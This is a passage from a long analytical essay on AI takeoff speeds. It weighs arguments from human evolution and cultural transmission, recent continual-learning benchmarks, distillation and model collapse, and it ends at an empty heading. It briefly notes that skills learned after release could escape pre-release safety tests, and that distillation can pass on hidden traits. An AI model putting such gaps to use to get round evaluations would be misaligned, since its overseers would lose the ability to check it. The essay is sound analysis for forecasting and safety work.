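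1. Natural selection in chimpanzees mostly favours things other than making technology, doing science or accumulating culture.
2. Simple changes might therefore make chimpanzees much better at these things, and natural selection would have had no particular reason to find them.
3. Natural selection can't look ahead. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little from passing on knowledge even when their group gains a lot.
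4. When circumstances change, an ability that used to make little difference to survival can start to matter and then improve quickly. Progress can be gradual in what natural selection favours and abrupt in everything else.
5. AI developers select for usefulness the whole time, so they will adopt changes that make their systems more useful as soon as they can.
6. The usefulness of AI should therefore rise fairly smoothly, even though human power did not.

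*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* compares evolution to a company that makes better and better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that cared about profit would have hired salespeople at the start, and its sales would have grown as its products improved.

Christiano likewise expects the first general AI systems to be weak, because if general intelligence is very useful, developers will accept slow or expensive systems to get it early. Yudkowsky finds this quite plausible, and agrees that aiming for generality should change the path of progress somewhat, but he objects that the new path need not be smooth. Human evolution, he argues, still shows that in some designs a small change brings a large, general gain, whatever natural selection favoured. A powerful general system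 might also follow a weak one within months if developers used a hundred times more computing power.

They also disagreed about how culture overtook genetic evolution. Christiano thought the two must have been about equally fast when it happened. By the same reasoning, AI systems should overtake human researchers when AI progress is roughly as fast as human progress, which he put at something like a doubling in usefulness per year. Yudkowsky asked when in prehistory human intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Estimates of culture's speed vary too much for anyone to give a date. Christiano's argument holds without one, because a process that speeds up gradually has to pass through the intermediate speeds, though it may not spend long at any of them.

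### Why other animals have so little culture

Ngo tests Christiano's argument by asking why no other animal has developed a culture like ours. Chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, but very little in the way of language, imitation or teaching. Ngo considers three explanations and gives a very rough probability that each is the most important:

- **Rich culture is not much use to animals whose other abilities are far below human level (40%).** More accurate copying makes skills last much longer, for example, and culture may be worth more in larger groups.
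- **Natural selection does not directly favour cultural skills in such animals (45%).** A speaker needs a listener, and the listener has to trust that the speaker isn't lying.
- **Cultural skills are too complex for such animals to evolve (15%).** Human infants' ability to pick up language seems very sophisticated, and it may build on earlier improvements in general thinking.

Only the 45% explanation fits Christiano's argument well. If either of the others is right, aiming directly at culture would not have made progress smooth, because cultural skills would have become useful or possible only once other abilities were in place. AI could then also improve abruptly when some missing ability arrived. Ngo has doubts about the 45% explanation too, because helping others raises the same problem of trust, yet it has evolved in chimpanzees and other animals, perhaps starting among relatives. He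 still gives the explanation a high probability because he thinks a few thousand years of deliberate breeding might well give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

Even if evolution did miss something simple, developers might do the same. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a critical book about an early type of network. Ngo also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

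Modern AI makes oversights easier in some ways, because developers don't write most of a system's workings. They set up a training process that produces a network they only partly understand. They also can't always train for what they want, so they may train a system on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over, as Ngo thinks happened with OpenAI's language model GPT-3. If a good idea works better with more computing power, finding it late could make the jump bigger, since computing power will have grown in the meantime.

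Ngo gave only a 30% chance that developers continually pursue every simple, powerful change, and a 50% chance that there are simple changes that would make animals much better at accumulating culture. One reader pointed out that if Christiano's argument needs both, these figures give it only about a 15% chance of being right. Ngo still moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, reasoning that a rebuttal to a rebuttal shouldn't change anyone's mind much about the original question. The 50% figure is also hard to interpret, because simple changes with large effects in animals could equally suggest that similar changes remain to be found in AI. Ngo later explained that "simple" meant something that perhaps 100,000 years of moderately strong selection for early forms of culture could produce.

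### Does the target matter more than the skill?

The AI researcher Rohin Shah replied that Ngo had misread the argument, which depends on what evolution and developers select for, not on how well they do it. If developers were no better at selecting than evolution but kept judging AI systems by their usefulness, Shah would still expect gradual progress.

Shah gives the example of someone who studies physics for years and then needs abstract algebra for a research problem. Their practice in physics lets them learn algebra much faster than a typical beginner. A graph would show a sudden jump in their algebra skill but not in their physics skill. Calling the late start on algebra an oversight would be odd, because the aim was to learn physics. Similarly, evolution was selecting for reproduction rather than culture, and Shah doubts that a monkey with a little culture would have had more offspring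 than other monkeys.

Shah also disputes the idea that less skilful developers make jumps more likely, because a deep understanding can produce a jump too, as it did with nuclear weapons. Ngo agrees that developers can find powerful changes when they look in the right place, but expects them to spend long periods looking in the wrong one.

Ngo also answered that culture eventually helps reproduction enormously, so one could equally well say that evolution was selecting for the right thing, but badly. Shah agreed that one could describe it this way, but didn't think the description helped predict anything. They came closest to a concrete disagreement over a thought experiment in which someone breeds monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thought the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than humans did, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking their progress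 would be about as abrupt as ours.

Shah is right that a good target makes a difference. Developers who want useful systems will keep a useful change once they have it, whereas natural selection may discard one that would only have helped generations later. But developers can only select among changes that someone has tried. A good target doesn't guarantee that improvements come in small pieces, or that people find them early. Ngo does mention one reason for smoother progress in AI. People can fill in for whatever an AI system does badly, so it can be valuable long before it can do a whole job, whereas an animal has to manage everything itself.

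### What each side needs

The human case supports a sudden rise in AI only if AI has yet to go through a change that could do for it what the change in human brains did for us. The human gain also can't have depended mainly on thousands of generations of shared learning, unless AI systems can get the benefits of that learning much faster. Finally, any weak version of the new ability must appear only shortly before the powerful one. If a weak general AI takes ten years to become a powerful one, Christiano is right even if the ability came from a single breakthrough.

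Christiano's argument depends on partial versions of the important abilities being useful in themselves, so that developers have something to build on. If culture is of little use until other abilities are nearly human, as in Ngo's 40% explanation, the same could be true of some ability that AI still lacks. The argument also requires that developers find the powerful changes before so much computing power has built up that a single idea causes a jump, and that the usefulness they can measure is a good guide to the abilities that matter. Even Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

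## Whether culture was a one-time gain that AI has already had

A sudden rise in human power is evidence about AI only if whatever caused it could also happen to AI. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that the cause was a one-time gain that AI development has, in effect, already had. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit replied that nobody understands the human case well enough to say so. Much of their disagreement is about prehistory, but experiments from 2026 bear directly on one of Pope's premises, about what happens to the things AI systems learn.

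### Learning that died with the learner

Pope's argument runs:

1. Learning within a lifetime is far faster than genetic evolution, but nearly all of what animals learn goes to waste when they die.
2. Humans became able to pass on a growing part of what they had learned. Each generation then had better material to learn from. (Pope's 100,000-fold estimate belongs to this step.)
3. Human power rose suddenly because this waste ended, and the brain did not have to improve suddenly for that to happen.
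4. AI developers don't waste learning on this scale. They put most of their computing power into training one large model.
5. AI therefore has no comparable gain waiting for it, and human history gives no reason to expect a comparable jump.

Pope says that to recreate the human situation, developers would have to give an inner learning process about a billion times more computing power than the outer process that designs it, then delete what the inner process learned after every small design change. Developers have tried milder versions, including one method that used 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner process as on the outer one. Later researchers got about the same results with almost none of the inner computing.

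One objection is that developers usually train each new model from scratch, which seems to lose what earlier models learned, much as death loses what a person learned. Pope answers that each leading model uses several times more computing power than the one before, so reusing earlier training would recover little. If each model uses ten times as much as the last, all the earlier models together used about 11% as much as the newest. If each uses three times as much, they used about 50%. Reusing all of that perfectly would help, but by far less than the factor Pope attributes to culture.

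Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps. Other carmakers may have to worry about fuel tanks, but they can't learn anything about fuel tanks from that company's explosions.

None of this rules out a fast takeoff. Pope thinks one could come from AI doing AI research, or from AI systems seeking out and refining their own training data. Pope expects either to produce a smaller relative jump than culture gave humans, and wants people to judge both from evidence about AI.

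### Was culture only a wider channel?

Kulveit objects first to the claim that animals' learning dies with them. Animals pass information to their young in many ways besides genes, including teaching, imitation, chemical signals and changes to the environment such as beaver dams. Monkeys also have mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it. These make up about 10% of the neurons in some frontal and parietal areas of the brain, a large share for what looks like a system for copying others. Kulveit asks why such a large gain was still available if animals already had the means to pass on learning. Perhaps they passed on as much as was worthwhile until some other change made learning from others more valuable.

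Pope answered that animals were already passing on as much as they could. A young animal may get a head start from what its parents passed on, but its own young get the same head start, so nothing builds up over generations. Human culture could pass on more and more. Kulveit doubts that animals had reached their limit, and thinks monkeys could pass on more than they do. The copying tests on children and apes help Pope's case, because the chimpanzees picked up very little know-how, regardless of how much their brains could handle in principle. But the tests can't show whether ancestral apes were unable to copy or had nothing worth copying.

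Kulveit's larger objection is that culture may be a new search process rather than more data. The search for useful practices runs in many brains at once, continues after they die and moves faster than genetic evolution. Kulveit credits this search with the discovery of fire, symbolic language and trade. It took off when each piece of culture began to produce more than one new copy on average, as in a nuclear chain reaction. Language might also have made existing channels more useful without widening them, much as modems let old telephone wires carry far more information.

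In a toy example, any human ancestor who repeats one exact string of 128 bits, as much information as 16 characters of plain text, can cast a spell that raises their fitness by 50%. For a million years, the ancestors could have had enough memory for such a string without ever finding the right one. Once someone found it, the rule given earlier for the spread of mutations suggests that it would spread through a population of 500,000 in roughly 50 generations, even if parents taught it only to their children. Measuring how much these ancestors could remember or pass on would not reveal that the jump was coming.

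The case is invented, and Kulveit doesn't claim that prehistory worked like this. It is meant to show that Pope's conclusion depends on knowing the mechanism, which might have been more like a lucky string than a wider channel. Pope later said that wasted learning need only have been one necessary cause among others. Kulveit thought this broadened the idea so much that it was hard to refute, and asked whether the energy stored in firewood would also count as a wasted resource.

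Kulveit seems right that Pope's conclusion is too strong. If people don't know what made culture take off, they can't be sure that AI has nothing similar ahead of it. But this is a reason for uncertainty and only weak evidence that a jump is coming. Kulveit is also sceptical of people who draw strong conclusions about AI from human evolution.

### A second acceleration

One reader of Pope's essay accepted its account of early humans but thought AI could still get a boost from culture, possibly a larger one, because there is now much more culture to use. The reader cited the scientific revolution, which came long after culture began, as evidence. Many traditions work even though nobody who follows them knows why, such as elaborate rules for preparing a food that happen to prevent poisoning, but science requires at least some people to understand what they are doing. There might similarly be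 a level of understanding at which an AI system could suddenly get much more out of text it had already read.

The reader imagined giving a copy of their 12-year-old self a thousand years to read the whole internet, and expected it to produce little of use. They thought a copy of their 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but had some chance of producing something extremely useful because it might know how to plan its own learning.

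Another reader replied that if developers use existing models to filter or write the training data for the next ones, the benefit should arrive over several model generations. Pope's essay gives examples of developers beginning to do this. An AI system that understood every existing book perfectly would still have to discover what nobody had written down. Pope describes science as humanity's way of improving and extending its own training data, and much of that data came from experiments.

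### What the written record leaves out

Language models start with a large part of humanity's written record, more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In this sense Pope is right that they have already had one cultural inheritance, but it is incomplete. *EdgeBench* (2026), a study by ByteDance's Seed research team, points out that private records and internal tools never reach the training data. Published work also tends to omit the trial and error behind it, how experts interpreted their evidence, and what they did when something failed. Franklin's library similarly could not replace being taught by the Netsilik.

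A model can pick up some of this missing knowledge while it works, but it doesn't automatically keep it. This is the weak point in Pope's claim that AI developers waste little learning. Kulveit suggests explaining something new to GPT-4, then checking in a new chat whether the model has retained it. By default it hasn't, because the explanation was only in the text of the first conversation and the numbers inside the model (its weights) never changed. That is much closer to the animal pattern than to the human one. As late as October 2026, Google Research's *The sleep framework* described language models as "largely static" once deployed.

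### How much models still lose

Within one long session, current models do learn. *EdgeBench* gave AI agents 134 tasks in areas such as software, science and mathematics, with at least 12 hours for each. Progress on single tasks was erratic, but the average best score so far, *S*, closely followed an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of time:

*S* = *C* / (1 + (*h*/*t*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time spent, *C* is the ceiling, *h* is the time needed to reach half of it, and *b* sets the steepness. If *h* were three hours and *b* were 1, an agent would reach 50% of its ceiling after three hours, 80% after 12 and 96% after 72. Part of the rise needs no learning, because repeated attempts produce some lucky results. But agents that kept their experience did better than agents that repeatedly started afresh, so they were using that experience. Among leading models released since September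 2025, learning speed doubled about every three months.

Carrying lessons from one problem to the next is harder for a system. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests this with sequences of related problems. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and inconsistent price formats. An agent that learns these quirks needs fewer queries for later questions. Halfway through, the tables and formats change, so some of what it learned becomes wrong.

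To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran every system with and without its earlier experience and calculated

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

A system that scores 40 out of 100 without experience and 55 with it has a gain of 25%.

| How the system kept its experience | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
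| Claude Code, which compresses long histories | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Notes written by the model | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| Mem0, which extracts and retrieves memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| ACE, which maintains a playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notes written by the model | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

Keeping the entire history worked about as well as the best dedicated memory system and much better than the worst, but this is only possible while the history fits into the amount of text a model can handle at once. Forgetting doesn't necessarily explain the whole gap between the best system's 25.4% and the maximum score, because the maximum may be unreachable and some systems remembered the evidence but drew the wrong lesson from it.

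Memory can even make a system worse. Asawa and colleagues saw agents hold on to early mistakes despite feedback. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) describes a test in which the facts changed partway through. An agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

The research group Epoch AI had models repeatedly play the same section of *Earthborne Rangers*, a board game obscure enough that they are unlikely to have memorised it, and let them take notes. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found no improvement over as many as 30 playthroughs. The models tried few different decks of cards and kept making the same tactical mistakes. A guide written by an experienced player added only 2 to 3.5 objectives out of 21, though a more detailed guide later helped more.

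Epoch then compared each model's score after eight practice games with its score without practice. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the difference was zero or negative at the end of July. By October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three later models, Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, improved almost as much as people did. The human figure comes from 13 people, and Epoch thinks its method may exaggerate how much they learned, so the remaining gap could be smaller than it looks.

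The same game produced something like Kulveit's string. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, which let it avoid much of the game's difficulty. Earlier models had played the card without working out its full potential, and banning it hardly changed the scores of the other leading models that Epoch tested. A discovery that would fit in a line of notes had caused a sudden rise, though it had no use outside the game.

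Astra also did well on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, when the software around it saved its reasoning from one request to the next. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions on 96% of the levels than the median person who completed them.

These systems keep what they learn as text or saved reasoning. A human brain changes when it learns, and some researchers want models to do the same. But a network stores all its skills in the same weights, so training it on something new can overwrite something old. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) trains a model to choose where in its network to store each new text, rewarding it for absorbing the text and penalising it for drifting from what it had already stored. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) adds a separate phase in which the model moves recent knowledge from its working text into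 its weights, and tests it on learning new languages one after another. Google Research's proposal also includes a sleep phase. *Continual Learning Bench* did not test methods that change the weights, so its results can't show how much they would add.

So by late 2026 AI models lost only part of what they learned during use. The best models could keep much of what they learned through a long session or a series of games if their history or notes were saved. A new session without those notes still started from the same weights. Developers could use saved transcripts to train the next model, which no animal could do with its parents' experience, but a lesson might have to wait for the next round of training.

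### How large the remaining gain could be

Nothing suggests that AI wastes learning on the billion-to-one scale that Pope describes in animals. Suppose a developer uses as much computing power to run a model as to train it, and the model could learn equally well from both. Keeping everything the model learned while running would double its total learning. If running it took ten times as much computing power as training it, the total would be eleven times what it learned in training. Both figures are probably too high, because many copies of a model meet the same problems and learn the same things.

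But the amount of learning is a poor guide to its value, as the 128-bit string and the card both show. A model may also learn things in use that the written record lacks, such as how a particular laboratory's equipment fails. A little of this knowledge could be worth more than another large collection of web pages.

Pope's distinction between a fixed head start and one that keeps growing matters more than the size of either. Better memory gives each session a fixed advantage if the memory fills up with old anecdotes, or if the model learns the quirks of one job and then stops improving. The advantage grows if each session's discoveries make the next session's easier. The curves in *EdgeBench* level off, but this doesn't establish that the advantage is fixed, because they describe fixed tasks with a highest possible score. A person practising one board game levels off too. Human knowledge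 kept growing because people used old solutions on new problems, and none of these tests is long or broad enough to show whether AI systems would do that.

The gain could also arrive more gradually than it did for humans. Partial memory is already useful, so developers have a reason to improve it bit by bit, as Christiano's argument would predict. But the change on *Earthborne Rangers* took only a few months, and a handful of measurements is too few to distinguish a steep trend from a jump. Either way, Epoch points out that if a model can pick up new skills on the job, tests before its release may miss dangerous abilities it acquires later.

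## How faithfully knowledge is copied

Keeping a lesson is of limited use if nobody else can learn it. Transmission fidelity is how accurately a skill or piece of knowledge passes from one holder to the next. Many researchers think humans have cumulative culture because they copy more faithfully than other animals. Computers copy files perfectly, but a new AI model often can't use an old model's files directly and has to learn from what the old model wrote.

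### Why small errors matter

Suppose each person who has a skill teaches it to one other person, and each lesson succeeds with probability *p*. Counting the first person, the skill lasts for an average of

1 / (1 − *p*)

people. At 90% it lasts for 10 people, at 95% for 20 and at 99% for 100. By contrast, going from 50% to 55% only raises the average from 2 to 2.2. This is why Ngo, in discussing why other animals have so little culture, treated accurate copying as something that could make culture much more worthwhile.

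A skill that lasts longer also has more chances to improve. If one holder in ten finds an improvement, the chance that a skill gains five improvements before it disappears is about 3% at 90% fidelity, 13% at 95% and 62% at 99%. Raising fidelity from 90% to 95% doubles the skill's average life but makes five improvements about four times as likely.

Complicated skills are harder to pass on intact. If a skill has 50 parts and a learner gets each one right 99% of the time, only 61% of lessons pass on the whole skill. When each learner teaches the next, the whole skill lasts for about 2.5 people on average. For 95% of lessons to succeed, learners would have to get each part right about 99.9% of the time.

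All of this assumes a single line of learners with no written record. An expert with several pupils has several chances to pass a skill on, and a pupil who gets a detail wrong may correct it later through practice.

### Keeping old ideas and finding new ones

Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a simulation to compare the effect of losing knowledge with the effect of different kinds of creativity. They tracked the skills and tools, or "traits", of a whole group. The group starts with two of ten possible basic traits. At each step, one of four things happens:

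- Someone invents another of the ten basic traits.
- Someone combines two existing traits into a new one.
- Someone modifies a trait, which adds a new version without necessarily replacing the old one.
- The group loses a trait.

The probabilities of the four events add up to 1, and each simulation runs for 5,000 steps. Every trait has a usefulness score. A modified trait starts with the score of the original, and a combination starts with the score of its better part. The simulation then adds a small random change, which can lower the score. Less useful traits are more likely to disappear.

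Lewis and Laland merged the number, complexity and usefulness of the traits into one measure of how cumulative the culture was. On its own, the loss rate explained 75% of the variation in this measure. The combination rate explained 30%, the modification rate 10%, and the invention rate had no significant effect. These figures overlap because raising one rate lowers the others. When Lewis and Laland varied the rates independently, loss still mattered most, but modification mattered more than combination.

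Cumulative culture appeared only when the loss rate was 0.5 or lower, and became much richer at 0.4. Much of this threshold follows from arithmetic. Three of the events add a trait and the fourth removes one, so with a loss rate of *L* the average number of traits changes by 1 − 2*L* per step. It falls at 0.6, stays level at 0.5 and rises at 0.4.

The weak effect of invention probably has a similar explanation. Once the group has all ten basic traits, only combination and modification can add more. In one example, with probabilities of 0.3 for invention, 0.1 for combination, 0.2 for modification and 0.4 for loss, the number of traits levelled off. With 0.1 for invention, 0.2 for combination, 0.3 for modification and the same loss rate, the number grew exponentially. After the basic traits have all been invented, the first group gains an average of 0.3 traits per step and loses 0.4, while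 the second gains 0.5 and loses 0.4. Allowing 20 basic traits gave similar results. The simulation doesn't let anyone invent something complex from scratch, but Lewis and Laland argue that real inventors rarely do so either.

The simulation also doesn't include copying. Lewis and Laland use the loss rate to represent fidelity because earlier mathematical work had shown that traits last much longer when people copy them accurately. Their result strongly supports the importance of keeping traits. It supports the importance of fidelity somewhat less strongly, because a group can also lose fewer traits by being larger or by writing things down.

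### When good copying evolves

*The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) uses a simulation to study the conditions under which natural selection would produce a species that depends on copying. The simulation starts with 50 groups of ten individuals and runs for 200,000 generations, equivalent to five or six million years of human evolution.

Each individual has a brain of size *b* and an amount of useful knowledge *a*, which can't exceed *b*. Individual learning fills a certain fraction of the brain on average. Social learning gives a learner, on average, a fraction *τ* (the fidelity) of what the teacher knows. Both involve some luck, so a pupil can end up knowing more than the teacher. The young first learn by themselves or from a parent. They may then get a second round, in which they can copy other members of the group, and the ability to tell who knows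 most can improve through evolution.

Large brains are costly, but knowledge makes up for some of the cost. The chance of dying before reproducing is

(*b*² / 10,000) × *e*^(−*λa*/*b*)

where *λ* is how much knowledge helps survival in a given environment. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If *λ* is 1 and the brain is full of useful knowledge, the chance falls to about 9%.

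Muthukrishna and colleagues called a culture cumulative if an individual learning alone would have less than a 0.1% chance of reaching the group's average knowledge. When everyone started as a social learner, such cultures evolved under a wide range of conditions once fidelity was above 85%. When everyone started as an individual learner, which is more realistic, fidelity had to be close to 100%. Copying doesn't help when nobody knows anything worth copying, so individual learners have to build up some knowledge first. Cumulative culture was also more likely to evolve if the environment made knowledge very beneficial and if the most knowledgeable individuals didn't have far more offspring than the rest. Under the right conditions, knowledge supported larger brains and groups, which produced and stored more knowledge.

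The near-100% figure may be too high. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they "stacked the deck" against social learning, because individuals who relied on it could miss the second round of learning. The 0.85 figure is a value of *τ*, the average share of the teacher's knowledge that a learner receives, whereas *p* in the chain formula is the chance that a whole skill survives. If each learner received exactly that share and learned nothing else, five successive lessons at 0.85 would leave only 44% of the original knowledge. A culture can still grow because some pupils do better than average and others then copy them.

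### From a threshold to a jump in AI

In 2020 this model led some writers on AI to take the possibility of sudden progress more seriously. They reasoned that evolution had gradually improved individual and social learning until the two set off a feedback loop between brains and culture. AI developers might likewise improve individual learning until AI systems had something worth copying, after which their abilities would rise very quickly. The model can also be used to answer Christiano's argument that human power rose abruptly only because evolution wasn't selecting for it, since a take-off occurs in the simulation even though natural selection favors knowledge throughout.

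This inference assumes that the model is right about human history, although it is only one of several plausible accounts. It also assumes that crossing a threshold in fidelity leads to sudden change. Muthukrishna and colleagues kept fidelity constant within each run, so the figure of 0.85 comes from comparing different simulated species and doesn't show how quickly any one species would change as its copying improved. A species could cross the threshold and still need thousands of generations to build up much knowledge.

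Learning may also take different resources for AI systems than for brains. Suppose the resources a brain needs grow with the square of how much it learns. One brain that learns 100 units then needs 10,000 units of resources, whereas 100 brains that learn one unit each need 100 in total, plus whatever it takes to share the results. If the resources an AI system needs are proportional to how much it learns, both arrangements need 100 and sharing saves nothing. This example ignores storage, although each brain would still have to be large enough to hold everything it copied. AI systems also don't have to pass on their knowledge before they die, but a shortage of computing power could make sharing worthwhile for them too. Copying people can only take AI systems as far as people have got, and after that they would have to make their own discoveries.

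Evolution also faced an obstacle that AI developers don't. Montrey and Shultz (2020), in *The evolution of high-fidelity social learning*, calculated how much an accurate copier can afford to pay for its ability when everyone else learns individually. The copier ends up no more skilled than the others, so its only advantage is that it avoids their trial and error. For each element of a skill, the highest cost worth paying is

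√(*cfv*) − *cv*

Here *c* is the cost of one trial, *f* is how far a beginner's first guess is from the best answer, and *v* is how strongly beginners stick to that guess. If *c* is 0.01, *f* is 0.5 and *v* is 2, individual learners make eight trials at a total cost of 0.08, and accurate copying has to cost less than that. On an easier problem, with *f* at 0.08, they make only two trials and the limit drops to 0.02.

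Accurate copying is therefore most likely to evolve when problems are hard and individuals already put a lot of effort into solving them. The benefits of cumulative culture take many generations to arrive, so they don't help it get started. Computers avoided this problem because engineers had built machines that copied files exactly long before there were useful AI models to copy.

### When faithful copying is unnecessary or harmful

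People can improve a tool without copying it closely. Zwirner and Thornton (2015), in *Cognitive requirements of cumulative culture*, gave 190 people five minutes to make a basket out of everyday materials that would carry as much rice as possible. Ten of them worked alone and made six baskets each. The others worked in chains of six. In some chains, people could only inspect earlier baskets and hear how much rice each had carried. In others, they watched earlier builders work or got advice from them.

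The baskets improved in all four conditions, and the amount of rice they carried didn't differ significantly between conditions. People who saw only finished baskets copied the choice of materials less faithfully, but their baskets still improved. Teaching made baskets sturdier. Excluding the first basket in each group, one of 50 broke when people were taught, compared with 10 when they watched, 14 when they inspected baskets and 15 when they worked alone. Some of the unfaithful copying was sensible, because people who knew that the previous basket had done badly changed more of its materials.

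People working alone improved at this task, so it can't show that loose copying would preserve something nobody could invent alone. In *Cumulative Culture*, Derex (2026) notes that loose copying works mainly for fairly simple tools whose design reveals how to make them. Derex and colleagues also cite experiments in which teaching or language made cumulative improvement more likely.

In *High-fidelity copying is not necessarily the key to cumulative cultural evolution*, Saldana, Fagot and colleagues (2019) rewarded baboons and children for not copying. A screen showed 16 squares, four of them highlighted, and the participant had to touch four others. Those four became the highlighted squares for the next participant. The baboons improved over ten generations, and by more than they did with random patterns. The children often copied the shape of the pattern but moved it to another part of the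 screen.

In an earlier experiment where baboons did have to copy, they reproduced 37% of the patterns correctly in the first generation and 72% in the twelfth. Saldana and colleagues suggest that the patterns had changed into ones that baboons find easier to reproduce. Accurate copying can therefore be a result of cultural evolution as well as a cause of it.

Copying also takes time away from exploring. *Conditions under which faithful cultural transmission through teaching promotes cumulative cultural evolution* (Nakata and Takezawa, 2023) describes a simulation in which learners searched a network of 60 points for six goals, with much larger rewards for the more distant ones. Each learner spent some rounds following a teacher's route and the rest exploring. When a lifetime lasted only ten rounds, more teaching led to better results. When it lasted 5,000 rounds, learners did best if they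 spent about 10% of their time following the teacher, and those who spent more than 70% did worse than learners with no teacher.

The simulation also included learners that never died or forgot. They improved much faster at first, but in the harder settings, generations of mortal learners with enough teaching eventually overtook them. Progress was rare when teachers always demonstrated the best route they knew. Results were better when teachers sometimes strayed from that route, perhaps because their students saw more of the network.

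Exact copying can also fail because conditions change. A toolmaker who repeats a teacher's movements on a stone of a different shape will get a different tool. Keeping every trait isn't always good either. Lewis and Laland's simulated cultures filled up with poor versions of traits when traits rarely disappeared but were often modified. *Modelling the emergence of open-ended cultural evolution* (Winters and Charbonneau, 2026) criticises earlier models for treating loss as neutral or harmful when a society may do better by simplifying what it has.

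Fidelity may not be a single quantity. Charbonneau (2019), in *Understanding Cultural Fidelity*, argues that researchers have no common scale for it, and that the same way of learning may be accurate for one tradition and inaccurate for another. A learner might copy the shape of a pot precisely but get the firing wrong. Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, conclude that high fidelity isn't unique to human culture, so it probably can't explain by itself why humans did so well. A single fidelity figure would be misleading for AI too, because AI systems pass on knowledge in several very different ways.

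### How AI systems pass on knowledge

The most faithful way to pass on a model's knowledge is to copy its weights. Developers can check that every digit is the same, so *p* is effectively 1. The copy has all the original's knowledge and all its mistakes. But a model with a different design generally can't use the old weights, so developers have to pass on the knowledge another way.

One option is distillation, or training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). In its classic form, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible answer, which contain more information than the answer alone. Many developers now train the student on text the teacher generates.

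In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported passing on its R1 model's abilities in this way, by training smaller models on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1's help. On problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, R1 scored 79.8%. A student about a twentieth of R1's size scored 72.6%, and a far smaller one scored 28.9%. Another model of the larger student's size, trained mainly by trial and error, scored only 47%. The larger student was an imperfect copy of R1, but it did much better than the model that learned mainly from its own practice. How much a student gained also depended heavily on its size, much as a pupil's brain limits what it can learn in Muthukrishna's simulation.

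Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody meant to teach. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They trained a "student", another copy of the same starting model, on those lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different starting models. A student can therefore lose some of its teacher's mathematical ability while picking up a trait that developers can't see in the training text.

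Errors can build up when models repeatedly retell a text. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield repeated five human retelling experiments with ChatGPT. Like people, it tended to keep stereotypes, threats and negative details and drop other material. In a study presented in 2025, Jérémy Perez and colleagues had models rephrase, continue or take inspiration from a text, then passed the result to the next model. The texts drifted more strongly towards certain typical forms when the instructions were looser. The baboons' patterns changed in a similar way, but a text that is easy for a model to reproduce may no longer be true.

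Notes are another lossy way to copy knowledge. In the 2026 memory tests described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost more than a quarter of the benefit of experience when it relied on its own notes instead of the full history, and GPT-5.4 lost about three-fifths. These losses occurred even though the notes didn't have to work for a different model. But the notes were shorter than the full history, and some loss may be acceptable if a system can keep using its notes when the history no longer fits in its context window.

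### Model collapse

The clearest example of copying errors in AI is model collapse, in which models get worse as each one trains on text written by the previous one. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When they kept 10% of the original articles in each round, the models got only slightly worse.

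Rare information disappears first. Suppose a fact appears in one document in 1,000, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 1,000 documents for its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact. If the successor sees nothing else, it can't learn the fact or pass it on. With 10,000 documents, the chance of losing this fact is less than one in 20,000, but rarer facts could still be lost.

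Shumailov's first set-up resembles the chain of learners at the start of this section, because each model learned only from its predecessor. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when developers keep the original data and add each model's output to it. In a simple statistical model, replacing the data in every round makes the error grow in proportion to the number of rounds. If the data accumulate instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times its level after the first round. They found the same contrast in experiments with language models and image generators.

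In 2025, Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues presented a less reassuring finding, that even a small, fixed share of model-written data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The two results are compatible, since an error that stays within limits can still be too large for a developer who wants continued progress. But neither analysis assumes that anyone checks the model-written data for mistakes. Developers can run a program or check the answer to a mathematics problem and discard the failures, which adds information that the earlier model didn't have.

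### Where copying could hold AI back

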